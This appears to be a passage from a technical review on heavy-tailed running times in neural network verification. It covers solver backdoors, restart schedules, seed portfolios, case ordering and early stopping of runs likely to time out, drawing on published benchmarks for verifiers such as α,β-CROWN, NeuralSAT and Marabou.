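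The 2005 study tested this model on random constraint problems. Gomes and colleagues ran a simple randomized solver at least 10,000 times on each problem and let every run finish. They recorded the depth of each dead subtree, fitted $p$ and $b$ to these records, and compared the predicted index with the one measured from the running times. They published this comparison for two problems:

| Problem | $p$ | $b$ | Predicted index | Measured index |
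|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variables, 8 values each | 0.66 | 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 17 variables, 8 values each | 0.54 | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The agreement is impressive because the model predicts running times from the shape of the tree. But the model counts only one dead subtree per run, so it technically gives a lower bound on the tail. The two problems are also small, with fitted depths of about a dozen levels.

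Adding constraints made the heavy tails disappear. In the 17-variable problems, running times were heavy-tailed when about 7% of all pairs of values were forbidden. The heavy tails disappeared at around 9%, well before the boundary at about 25%. Near the boundary, depths no longer followed the exponential pattern, and all the runs took about equally long. Some of the longest runs on the loosely constrained problems were longer than any run on the tightly constrained ones. A dead subtree with few constraints is large because the solver meets few contradictions that would let it cut branches early.

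More powerful solvers showed heavy tails on more of these problems, including some closer to the boundary. If verification follows the same pattern, better bounds may make some uniformly slow queries usually fast but occasionally very slow.

### Backdoors

The model doesn't explain how short runs avoid dead subtrees. On the delivery planning problem, roughly 2% of runs finished within 200 backtracks, while 70% needed more than 100,000. Gomes and colleagues suggested that a few critical variables largely determine the values of the others. A run finishes quickly if it sets the critical variables correctly at the start, but if it starts with other variables, it may try an enormous number of settings that don't matter.

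Later researchers made this idea precise as a backdoor, a set of variables that leaves an easy problem once they have values. "Easy" means that a fixed, fast method can finish the job. Gomes and Walsh distinguish two kinds:

- A weak backdoor has at least one setting from which the fast method finds a solution.
- A strong backdoor lets the fast method find a solution or rule one out under every setting.

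The delivery planning problem has a reported backdoor of 12 variables out of nearly 7,000. Twelve yes-or-no variables have only 4,096 settings, so a solver that branches on them first needs very little search. In random logical formulas with three variables per rule, known as random 3-SAT, the backdoor seems to contain about 30% of the variables. For a formula with 100 variables, the backdoor would have about 30 variables, with about a billion possible settings.

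For a ReLU network, the variables are the on/off states of the unstable neurons, and the fast method is the verifier's bound computation in each case. A weak backdoor is a set of neurons with a setting that leads directly to a counterexample. A strong backdoor of $k$ neurons guarantees an answer after at most $2^k$ cases, however many other neurons are unstable.

In the two-neuron network from Duong and colleagues, $x_4$ is a strong backdoor by itself, because one split on it settled the query. If the verifier splits on $x_3$ first, it settles the "off" case, but the "on" case keeps the same loose bound of 1 and needs another split on $x_4$, so the search ends with three cases instead of two.

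If backdoors are small, only a few of the unstable neurons matter, which would help explain why Kaulen and colleagues found that the number of unstable neurons was a weak predictor of timeouts. But the size of backdoors in trained image classifiers is still unknown.

### Poor splits in an aircraft network

An early experiment on the ACAS Xu networks shows how much the choice of split can matter. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) split the ranges of the five inputs instead of splitting on neurons. The older rule halved the input that might change the output most. The new rule used shadow prices, which measure how much a linear program's optimum changes when a constraint moves slightly. It chose the split that should leave the neurons closest to stable. Each network had a three-hour time limit.

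For property 3, which holds on every network tested, the new rule reduced the number of cases from 464 to 164 and the running time by almost two thirds. For property 6, the older rule timed out after more than 1,800 cases, while the new one completed the proof in 1,210. The older rule did better on property 8, where it needed 95 cases and the new one needed 245.

Property 2 looks most like the earlier puzzles, because every completed run on it found a counterexample:

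| Property 2 | Older rule | Shadow prices |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, out of 34 networks | 4 | 2 |
| Cases on the 30 networks that both rules solved | 799 | 553 |
| Cases on all 34 networks, including timeouts | 17,619 | 6,927 |

If the two counts are comparable, the four networks on which the older rule timed out account for 95% of its cases. The new rule found a counterexample on two of those four. The older rule had spent three hours on those two networks without finding one, which is consistent with being stuck in a dead subtree.

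Histograms of branch depth also differ between the two kinds of query. With the older rule, branches for property 1, which holds, had an average depth of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. For property 2, excluding timeouts, the average was 17.9 and the standard deviation 9.0. The wider variation where counterexamples exist fits the results on puzzles. But the search was depth-first and stopped at the first counterexample, and that alone can produce a lopsided tree. The histograms also count all branches rather than dead subtrees, so they can't be used to estimate $p$.

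### Logical formulas written as networks

Some verification queries are combinatorial puzzles in disguise. The 2026 competition included a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks. A simple construction shows how this can work. Give each logical variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and consider the rule "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The expression

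$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x - z)$$

equals 1 if the inputs are 0 or 1 and break the rule, and 0 if they are 0 or 1 and satisfy it. To discourage values in between, add $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable. This term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between them.

The sum of all these terms is never negative, and it equals zero only at a setting that satisfies every rule. The property "the output is always positive" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A formula with 50 variables and 213 rules needs 263 neurons, slightly fewer than an ACAS Xu network has. Random 3-SAT formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at this ratio of about 4.26 rules per variable.

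This is the most direct link between the two fields, but it is weak evidence about heavy tails in ordinary verification because the networks are untrained and their structure comes from the formula. Formulas near the boundary may not produce heavy tails either, since the 2005 study found uniformly long runs near the boundary of its own problems. Loosely constrained formulas would be a better choice for looking for heavy tails with this construction.

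### Closing a proof and finding a counterexample

The main problem with the analogy is that most of the evidence for heavy tails comes from problems with solutions, which correspond to queries with counterexamples. On such a query, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so its running time depends heavily on the order in which it visits cases. A run may go straight to a counterexample or first explore a large subtree that contains none.

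If the property holds, there is no counterexample, so the whole tree is a dead subtree and the verifier has to close every final case. As long as the choice of split in each case depends only on that case, visiting the cases in a different order doesn't change the total work. Only different splits or tighter bounds can make the tree smaller. Some verifiers are exceptions, such as NeuralSAT, which uses what it learns from closed cases to rule out others.

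Random mistakes also tend to average out in a proof. Suppose each split is independently useless with some probability. To waste ten full levels, the verifier would have to make $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ useless splits, which is far less likely than a single unlucky choice at the top of a search for a solution. This may be why Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems.

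A deterministic branching rule can make the same mistake in every branch. If it always ranks the same ten irrelevant neurons above the useful ones, it splits on all ten first, and the tree grows by a factor of 1,024. Long proofs could therefore be common across queries even if the running time on any one query barely varies between runs.

Several features of current verifiers weaken the analogy further. Most are nearly deterministic, so repeated runs on the same query vary little by chance. They also try an attack before the tree search, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks often expose non-robust queries quickly. Many of the queries with solutions therefore never reach the tree search. The attack is more like local search, and the local search program Walksat showed no heavy tail on the delivery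 planning problem.

α,β-CROWN also processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. If the index is 0.5 and the verifier runs 1,024 times as fast, the unfinished share at any given limit falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$, but the slope of the tail stays the same. In a search for a counterexample, a batch has a further advantage if its cases come from different parts of the tree, because a single dead subtree then can't hold up the whole search.

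### Which proofs time out?

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 queries that they had constructed to be robust. They proved robustness mathematically for most types of query but relied on a numerical check for polynomial networks. The time limit was 600 seconds, except on two older benchmarks they also used, where it was 360 seconds. All runs used a 32-core processor and no graphics processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

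The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the nine query types. The last column is calculated by subtracting the timeouts from the published averages.

| Type of query | Intended source of difficulty | Solved | Average per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on the region | A deep network after a layer with constant output | 5 of 5 | 4 s |
| Exclusive activations | In each pair of unstable neurons, at least one is always on | 13 of 14 | 29 s |
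| Exact radius | $\epsilon$ may be just below the largest safe value | 19 of 31 | 17 s |
| Input corners | Many neurons close to switching | 19 of 22 | 102 s |
| Paired biases | Two neurons share an input but have different constants | 36 of 46 | 59 s |
| Polynomial networks | A curved decision boundary close by | 16 of 22 | 18 s |

Size alone doesn't make a query slow. In the first row, the later part of the network had up to 50 layers, but the input to that part never changed within the allowed region. In the "exclusive activations" and "paired biases" rows, the neurons' values depend on each other, so a verifier that treats them separately can get very loose bounds. On the exclusive activations, PyRAT solved all 14 queries in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou solved only two. The speed of these proofs can therefore depend on the verifier's method, even though there is no counterexample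 to find by luck.

To explain the timeouts, Troxell and colleagues give each query a "difficulty profile" with five measurements:

- the smallest margin found by sampling inputs
- the looseness of a simple bound, relative to that margin
- the share of neurons that are unstable
- the variety of slopes that the margin has within the allowed region
- the effective number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive

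The last measurement is the average of $\|g\|_1^2/\|g\|_2^2$ over sampled inputs, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin. It equals 1 if only one input coordinate affects the margin and $r$ if $r$ coordinates affect it equally.

The share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs. In Oval21, a set of image classification queries, each of queries 10 to 16 went unsolved by at least three of the five verifiers. All seven had more than 1,000 effective inputs, over twice the highest value in the other older benchmark, MNIST_fc. These are associations on selected queries, and Troxell and colleagues don't claim that the profile accounts for all the variation in running time.

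In MNIST_fc, the simple bound's relative looseness was at least 200,000 on the last 16 of the 90 queries, several orders of magnitude higher than on the rest. If every level of splits halved the looseness, reducing it 200,000-fold would take about 18 levels, or roughly 200,000 cases. If each level removed only 30% of the looseness, it would take about 34 levels and 20 billion cases. Real verifiers start from tighter bounds, but the example shows how a modest difference in split quality can decide whether a proof finishes.

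The same reasoning could produce a power law across proofs without any luck in the search. Suppose the initial looseness is $L$, each level multiplies it by $c$, and a case closes once the looseness is smaller than the margin $m$. The proof then needs

$$2^{\ln(L/m)/\ln(1/c)} = \left(\frac{L}{m}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1/c)}$$

cases. If $L$ is similar across queries and margins near zero are evenly spread, the share of queries that need more than $t$ cases is proportional to $t^{-\ln(1/c)/\ln 2}$. This is the formula for dead subtrees with $b = 2$ and $c$ in place of $p$, so $c = 0.71$ again gives an index of about 0.5. The weak point is the assumption that each level reduces the looseness by the same factor.

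A separate experiment on the polynomial networks gives rough support to the model's prediction that queries closer to the decision boundary are harder. Troxell and colleagues placed each allowed region at a chosen distance from a known point on the boundary and gave α,β-CROWN 300 seconds. It proved all five queries at a distance of 0.005, four of five at 0.001, and one of five at 0.0001.

The running times fit this explanation less well. In the five settings with any timeouts, α,β-CROWN proved 14 of 25 queries and timed out on 11. The published averages imply that none of the 14 proofs took more than about 35 seconds. If the number of cases grew gradually as the margin shrank, we would expect some proofs to finish between 35 and 300 seconds. The Marabou benchmark has a similar gap. With only 25 queries, the gap here could be partly chance, but it suggests that further splitting did little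 for the queries that the verifier couldn't prove early.

Timeouts that look like bad luck in the search may also have a systematic cause. In another set of polynomial queries, α,β-CROWN timed out on a network of degree 17 but proved two of degree 18 in under 10 seconds each. At the same distance of 0.005, it timed out on all four networks of odd degree and proved all 12 of even degree. NeuralSAT also timed out on the four odd ones and proved all but one of the even ones. A likely reason is that even powers curve in only one direction, while higher odd powers change their direction of curvature at zero and are harder to enclose between straight lines.

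## Do restarts and randomization help?

Restarting a search with different choices helps a great deal when a solver's running time varies widely between runs on the same problem, but otherwise it mostly wastes time. The best evidence from neural network verification is that NeuralSAT solved 58 of 60 hard queries with restarts and 38 without them. But NeuralSAT keeps some information from before a restart, so this result doesn't show that different choices alone would help.

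### How a cutoff changes the mean

Suppose a randomized solver runs until it finishes or reaches a restart cutoff $c$, and then starts again with new random choices. Each run finishes with probability $P(X \le c)$, so the solver needs $1/P(X \le c)$ runs on average. A run takes $E[\min(X,c)]$ on average, since it stops at $c$ at the latest. The mean total time is therefore

$$\frac{E[\min(X,c)]}{P(X \le c)}.$$

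Take the power law from the earlier example, with a minimum of 1 second and a tail index of 0.5. Its mean is infinite. With a cutoff, the mean becomes

$$\frac{2\sqrt{c}-1}{1-1/\sqrt{c}},$$

which is smallest at a cutoff of about 2.9 seconds.

| Cutoff | Runs that finish | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 5% | 24 s |
| 2 s | 29% | 6.2 s |
| 3 s | 42% | 5.8 s |
| 10 s | 68% | 7.8 s |
| 100 s | 90% | 21 s |
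| 1,000 s | 97% | 64 s |
| None | 100% | infinite |

Setting the cutoff several times too long does little harm here, but setting it slightly too short can be much worse, since no run would ever finish with a cutoff of 1 second or less.

Restarts also remove the heavy tail. *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (Gomes, Selman and Kautz, 1998) shows that the total time has an exponentially decaying tail, whatever the distribution of a single run, because each failed run multiplies the chance of still being unfinished by the same factor, $1 - P(X \le c)$. In the example, 10% of searches last more than 100 seconds without restarts, compared with about one in 75 million with a 3-second cutoff.

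The benefit doesn't depend on the tail being an exact power law. The log-normal distribution that matched this example up to 100 seconds has a mean of 94 seconds, and restarting after 4 seconds reduces it to about 5. For an exponential distribution, restarts make no difference, because a run that has lasted a minute has the same expected remaining time as a new one. If running times follow a narrow bell curve, restarts increase the mean, because a run that has lasted a long time is probably about to finish.

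### Choosing cutoffs in advance

The best cutoff depends on the distribution, which the user usually doesn't know. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, proposed a fixed schedule of cutoffs that works reasonably well for any distribution:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

The run lengths are multiples of some unit, such as one second or 100 backtracks. To extend the schedule, we repeat everything so far and add one run twice as long as the longest. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 of the 32 units. If the best cutoff is 4 units, the solver has spent a quarter of its time on runs of that length.

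The number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time, so the slowdown from not knowing the best cutoff also grows slowly. If the best cutoff gives a mean running time of $\ell$ units, the schedule's mean is at most on the order of $\ell \log \ell$. Luby and his coauthors also proved that no other schedule chosen without knowing the distribution improves on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For the power law above, with a unit of one second, the schedule takes about 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for the best cutoff.

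The schedule is slow for a search that takes the same time on every run. Suppose a proof needs 512 seconds whatever choices the solver makes, and each restart discards all progress. With a fixed cutoff of 500 seconds, the solver would never finish. With the schedule, it would finish after 5,120 seconds, because it would spend 512 seconds on each of the ten run lengths from 1 to 512 seconds. Doubling the cutoff after every run would take 1,023 seconds, about twice as long as a search without restarts. Gomes and colleagues also raise the cutoff gradually in practice, so that their solvers can still prove that a problem has no solution.

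### Restarts in planning and scheduling

In 1998, Gomes and colleagues randomized two fast solvers, much as in their 2000 experiments, and added a cutoff on the number of backtracks. One solver was Satz, which works on logical formulas, and the other was a scheduling program built with a commercial library.

| Problem | Original solver | Randomized, with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery planning | 108 min | 95 s |
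| Adder circuit with 32 gates | over 24 h | 165 s |
| Adder circuit with 31 gates | over 24 h | 17 min |
| Tournament with 14 teams | 411 s | 250 s |
| Tournament with 16 teams | over 24 h | 1.4 h |
| Tournament with 18 teams | over 48 h | about 22 h |
| Stacking blocks | 30 min | 23 min |

The gains from restarts range from a factor of 1.3 on the blocks problem to more than 500 on the larger circuit. The blocks problem is a useful control because Gomes and colleagues tried a wide range of cutoffs on it and found no sign of a heavy tail.

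These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of restarts. The right-hand column uses cutoffs that Gomes and colleagues found by trial and error, and it excludes the time spent finding them. The figure for 18 teams comes from a single success, after about 20 tries of roughly an hour each.

The results for different cutoffs on the delivery problem show where the gain comes from:

| Cutoff, in backtracks | Runs that succeed | Mean backtracks in total |
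|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, 16 backtracks, almost 1% of runs succeed. Most runs would need over 100,000 backtracks, which takes more than an hour, so restarting until a short run succeeds is faster than waiting for one typical run to finish. Restarts therefore save time on typical searches as well as on the few unlucky ones.

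The cutoff mattered much less for the 16-team tournament than for the delivery problem. In the tournament, cutoffs from 200 to a million backtracks all gave means between 0.7 and 2.5 million. On the delivery problem, reducing the cutoff from 16 to 4 multiplied the mean by almost 80.

### Unlucky runs and hard queries

All of these gains depend on running times varying between runs on the same query. A heavy tail across different queries, which a verification benchmark might show, is not evidence that restarts would help.

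If running times follow a power law with index 0.5 and 10% of queries time out at a limit of 100 seconds, the effect of restarting every unfinished search once, after 50 seconds, depends on why running times vary. If each query has a fixed running time, queries that need between 50 and 100 seconds no longer finish, and the timeout rate rises to 14%. If the queries are equally hard and only the runs vary, each query gets two independent attempts of 50 seconds, and the timeout rate falls to 2%.

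Running times probably vary less across runs in verification than in the 1998 problems, because the property holds for many of the queries that reach the tree search, and a lucky guess can't end a proof early. The queries that timed out under all five seeds in *SoundnessBench* are consistent with this. A restart could still shorten a proof, but only if some split orders are much better than the verifier's usual one.

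### Restarts in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from programs that solve logical formulas. When a bound closes a case, NeuralSAT works out which on/off choices were responsible and records a learned clause, which states that no counterexample can combine them. If the responsible choices were "neuron 3 on" and "neuron 7 off", then any counterexample must have neuron 3 off or neuron 7 on. Whenever the search later turns neuron 3 on, NeuralSAT can turn neuron 7 on without a split.

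Duong and colleagues' NeuralSAT restarts when the search has examined a set number of cases, for example 300, or has run for a set time, for example 50 seconds. It then discards the search tree and splits in a different order, but keeps the learned clauses. Keeping them is safe because they are facts about the network and the property, so they hold in any search tree.

The time a clause will save is hard to predict, because it saves time only if the search would otherwise have explored the combinations it excludes. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 choices. They point out that such a clause can rule out $2^{62{,}448}$ combinations of neuron states, but this is only one in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, of all the combinations.

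Duong and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the effect of restarts, with 60 robustness queries on 42 CIFAR-10 networks. They excluded queries that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. Every property in the benchmark holds, so solving a query means proving the property. Within a limit of 1,800 seconds, NeuralSAT solved 20 more queries (53% more) with up to three restarts than with none. The median number of split decisions fell by 9%, even though each restart repeats some work.

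The 10 fastest queries took longer with restarts. The delay is limited because three restarts at 50 seconds each take at most about 150 seconds, or 8% of the time limit. The last search can then run without another restart.

Restarts let NeuralSAT solve 20 more of the 60 queries. This is a large gain, and it came on proofs, where restarts without memory help least. But α,β-CROWN, a strong verifier, solved all 60 queries in the same comparison without restarts or clause learning. MN-BaB, which doesn't learn clauses either, solved 47.

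### Separating restarts from VeriStable's other changes

VeriStable is an extension of NeuralSAT by Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. It makes three main changes:

- Stabilization solves extra optimization problems during the search to show that some neurons can no longer switch, so that the search needn't split on them.
- Parallelism processes many cases at the same time.
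- Restarts follow a rule adapted from solvers for logical formulas. VeriStable restarts when it has processed too many cases or when too many are still waiting.

The second condition in the restart rule depends on the shape of the search as well as its length. A long list of waiting cases suggests that the splits so far have closed very few cases.

Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solves 12 times as many queries as NeuralSAT on a benchmark of 51 hard queries, with a 900-second limit. Their results for each combination show that restarts account for only a small part of this:

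| Version | Queries solved, out of 51 | Average time, including timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilization | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallelism | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallelism and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallelism and stabilization | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

With restarts, VeriStable solves three more queries without stabilization (21%) and 10 more with it (26%). The other two changes together had already raised the number solved from 4 to 38. The gain of 10 is more convincing than the gain of three, which could easily be chance, but the choice of queries may slightly favour the full version. Duong and colleagues excluded 39 queries that no verifier had solved, so some queries may have been included only because VeriStable solved them.

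Adding restarts to parallelism raised the average time from 713 to 741 seconds, which Duong and colleagues attribute to the three newly solved queries. But if timeouts count as 900 seconds, as the figures imply, solving a query that previously timed out can only lower the average. The increase must then come from the 14 queries that the parallel version could already solve.

Restarts slowed these 14 queries by an estimated 45% or more on average. Without restarts, they took about 220 seconds each. With restarts, the 17 solved queries took about 7,190 seconds in total. Even if the three newly solved queries used the full 900 seconds each, the other 14 must have averaged at least 320 seconds.

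The full version shows a similar trade-off. Restarts appear to slow roughly the first 23 queries on the cactus plot and speed up the remaining 25. A user who wants answers to a few hard queries would accept this, but someone with thousands of mostly easy queries might not. The simplest compromise is to delay the first restart until the easy queries have finished.

### Do restarts need learned clauses?

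Duong and colleagues argue in their work on NeuralSAT that restarts are unlikely to help verifiers that don't learn clauses, because such a restart only randomizes the order and carries no information forward.

The 1998 experiments show that this reason isn't enough. Satz is a version of a search procedure from 1962, which predates clause learning. Gomes and colleagues describe only basic bookkeeping that stops the search from revisiting parts of the tree, and their analysis treats successive runs as independent. On the delivery problem, a run could also learn very little before the cutoff of 16 backtracks, yet restarts made Satz about 68 times as fast. Duong and colleagues cite this work as their motivation for adding restarts to NeuralSAT.

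Their conclusion could still be right for another reason. The problems in the 1998 experiments all had solutions, so a lucky run could stop almost at once. The 60 queries in the NeuralSAT experiment have no counterexamples. If every reasonable split order leads to a proof of about the same size, a restart without memory repeats the work. Restarting might even make things worse, because a verifier that avoids its previous order may have to use splits that its branching rule ranks lower.

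Learned clauses change this, because the second search doesn't have to repeat everything the first one did. Even a short, failed search can then contribute to a proof. This would explain why restarts helped NeuralSAT on queries where luck alone shouldn't have helped much.

Duong and colleagues don't report testing a version of NeuralSAT that restarts but deletes its clauses. They say this would amount to rerunning the verifier with a different seed and would have limited benefit. Running the 60 queries three times each with an 1,800-second limit per run would take at most 90 hours on one machine. If that version also solved close to 58 queries, the benefit of restarting would come mainly from the new split orders. If it solved 38 or fewer, the clauses would be essential.

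### Sharing facts between search trees

BICCOS, a method built into α,β-CROWN, gives some indirect evidence on this question. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, use closed cases in much the same way as learned clauses, but turn them into inequalities. Let $z_i$ be 0 if neuron $i$ is off and 1 if it is on. If the verifier closes the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must satisfy

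$$z_1 + z_3 \ge 1.$$

Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. The bound computation lets each $z_i$ take fractional values until the search splits on that neuron. The cut excludes combinations such as $z_1 = z_3 = 0.3$, so it can tighten a bound before the verifier splits on either neuron.

This cut is useless in the tree that produced it, though, because every other case there already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on and so satisfies the inequality. One way BICCOS deals with this is to drop some of the splits and check whether the remaining ones still close the case. If "neuron 3 off" is enough alone, the cut becomes $z_3 \ge 1$, which also helps elsewhere in the same tree.

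The second way is multi-tree search. Before the main search, BICCOS grows several shallow trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them. After a short time, it keeps the tree it has expanded most often and drops the others. This resembles a series of restarts with learned clauses, except that the early searches run side by side.

Zhou and colleagues tested these parts on ten sets of queries, with a 200-second limit on most of them. Compared with the same verifier without cuts, the basic version of BICCOS increased the share of verified queries on all ten, by between 1.5 and 6.7 percentage points. Multi-tree search then had almost no effect:

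| Change from adding multi-tree search | Sets of queries |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.5 points | 2 |
| No change | 4 |
| Loss of 0.5 to 1 point | 3 |
| Loss of 3.3 points | 1 |

The largest loss is one query in a set of only 30. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that multi-tree search significantly boosts performance, citing a CIFAR-10 network on which verified accuracy rises to 54.5%. That figure comes from an automatically configured version of BICCOS. Adding multi-tree search alone raised the network's verified accuracy from 52.0% to 52.5%.

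Reusing facts from closed cases therefore helped consistently, but collecting them from extra trees didn't help consistently. This fits the view that memory matters more than variety for proofs. However, it doesn't test restarts directly, because the extra trees are shallow and short-lived, and BICCOS already gets useful cuts from its main tree.

### Running several seeds at once

Instead of restarting one search, a user with several processors can start many searches at the same time and stop when the first one finishes. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a portfolio mode of this kind. Each worker solves the same query with a different random seed. (Marabou can also divide a query between workers, which avoids duplicate work.)

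The randomness comes from DeepSoI, a procedure that Marabou runs at each point in the search. DeepSoI measures how badly a candidate counterexample violates the rules of the network's neurons, then makes random changes to reduce the violation. If the violation reaches zero, the counterexample is real. DeepSoI also scores neurons to decide where to split next. A different seed can therefore change how soon Marabou finds a counterexample, and may also change the shape of a proof.

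If single runs follow a power law with index $a$ and $k$ independent runs start together, the chance that all of them are unfinished at time $t$ is

$$\left(t^{-a}\right)^k = t^{-ka}.$$

A portfolio runs $k$ copies of the verifier in parallel with independent seeds and stops when one finishes. If running times follow a Pareto distribution with tail index $a$, the portfolio's index is $ka$. With $a = 0.5$ and a minimum time of 1 second, four workers have an index of 2 and finish in 2 seconds on average, using 8 processor-seconds. Restarts with the best cutoff use less computing, 5.8 processor-seconds on average, but the user waits almost three times as long. A portfolio also needs no cutoff. However, if the query takes the same time under every seed, four workers use four times the computing and finish no sooner.

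### Changing the order of the cases

Restarts change which neurons the verifier splits on. A less drastic approach keeps the same splits but visits the most promising cases first. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) do this with a verifier called Oliva in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

Oliva uses two measurements to estimate how likely each case is to contain a counterexample. One is the case's depth, since a deeper case has fewer approximated neurons and an apparent violation there is more likely to be real. The other is how far the case's bound falls short of proving the property. The greedy version always moves to the case with the highest estimate. The randomized version uses simulated annealing, so it also chooses cases with lower estimates, often at first and more rarely as the search goes on. This is meant to protect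 the search from misleading estimates.

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a basic branch-and-bound verifier that visits cases in the order they arrive. They used 690 queries and a 1,000-second time limit, and chose $\epsilon$ for each image so that the basic verifier needed at least one split.

| Network | Queries | Order of arrival | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
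| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |
| Total solved | 690 | 276 | 539 | 510 |

The largest speed-ups were 25-fold on MNIST and 81-fold on CIFAR-10, where the randomized version reached 75-fold. The median speed-up was much smaller, about 2.2 over all networks and barely above 1 on MNIST. On its worst query, the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the basic verifier.

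The speed-ups depend strongly on whether a counterexample exists. The mean speed-up for each network and version was between 1.3 and 6.0 on queries with a counterexample, and between 0.84 and 1.5 on queries whose property holds. We would expect this from a method that only reorders the cases, since a proof has to close all of them anyway.

An initial attack might find some of the same counterexamples without tree search. But NeuralSAT, which ran a random attack first, solved only 343 of the queries, and greedy Oliva solved 226 that NeuralSAT didn't. The tests ran on a machine with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, which probably slowed NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, since both normally use a graphics processor for large networks. So it's unclear how much of Oliva's lead would remain on the hardware they're designed for.

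Randomization itself added little. The randomized version solved 29 fewer queries than the greedy one in the run that Zhang and colleagues tabulate. They also ran it five times on every query, and in each run most of the running times were between half and twice those of the greedy version.

Five runs per query are too few to describe the tail for any one query, but pooling the runs across queries can show whether extremely long runs are common. If 1% of runs were extremely long, five runs on each of 500 queries would include about 25 of them. Zhang and colleagues report largely consistent results between runs, with some differences on queries that take between 100 and 600 seconds. This suggests that the order of cases doesn't often cause extreme delays. It doesn't rule out delays from an unlucky choice of splits, since both versions choose splits by the same rule.

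The two versions solve slightly different sets of queries. The greedy one solved 40 that the randomized one missed, but missed 11 that the randomized one solved. Running both would solve 550 queries, 2% more than the greedy version alone, but would take up to twice the computing time.

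## How should a fixed computing budget be spent when some queries will never finish?

With a fixed number of computing hours, giving every query a short run before giving any query a long one will usually solve more queries. In the baseline runs of Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN spent about 89% of its time on queries it didn't solve, so most of the possible savings would come from those queries. Unlike restarts, which change how a verifier searches within a query, the methods below mostly leave the search unchanged and decide which queries, parts of queries or networks get more time.

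### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Kaulen and colleagues let a verifier run for 10 seconds, pause it, and predict whether it will answer the query before the 600-second limit. They make the prediction with a random forest, a set of 200 decision trees that each vote after a series of yes-or-no tests on measurements of the run. If the forest predicts a timeout with more than 99% confidence, they stop the run and record "unknown". Otherwise the verifier runs for another 10 seconds, and a second forest, trained on data from that later point, makes the next prediction.

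Some of the measurements describe the query and stay fixed:

- the gap between the two highest class scores on the unaltered image
- the smallest margin that the opening attack reached
- the bounds from the quick methods
- the number of unstable neurons

The rest describe the search and change as it runs:

- the number of cases examined, and the total including those still waiting
- the share of cases already closed
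- the current lower bound on the margin
- the depth of the search tree
- the time that the latest batch of cases took

The fixed measurements show how far the bound has to rise, but not how much each split will raise it. Two queries can start with the same bound, but after a minute one search may have few cases waiting and a bound close to zero, while the other has a growing list of cases and a bound that has barely moved. For α,β-CROWN, the number of cases and the current lower bound influenced the predictions most, except on the networks 5 100 and 8 100, where the attack margin and the quick bounds mattered most. α,β-CROWN starts with mixed-integer programming on those two networks, so at first it probably had no search tree to measure.

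Among queries that ran past the first check, the method caught 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly flagged 5% of the solvable queries. It cut running time by 64%, averaged equally over the 27 pairs of verifier and benchmark, and cut total running time by 77%, from 1,072 hours to 242. The verifiers lost only 41 of the 13,348 answers they had found without early stopping (0.3%), because most answers came before the first check.

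CIFAR-100 with α,β-CROWN is a good case, and the results at three confidence thresholds show what the last few answers cost:

| Confidence needed to stop a run | GPU hours | Queries solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 | 343 |
| 90% | 2.07 | 356 |
| 99% | 4.91 | 360 |
| Never stop early | 24.73 | 361 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% takes about 5 minutes per extra answer, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes about 43 minutes per extra answer. Getting the one answer that early stopping still misses takes almost 20 hours.

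The method did worst where it had few examples to learn from. On Marabou, VeriNet solved only about 15 queries after the first check, and early stopping lost eight of them. On Conv Small, α,β-CROWN lost 10 queries and saved only about 16 minutes.

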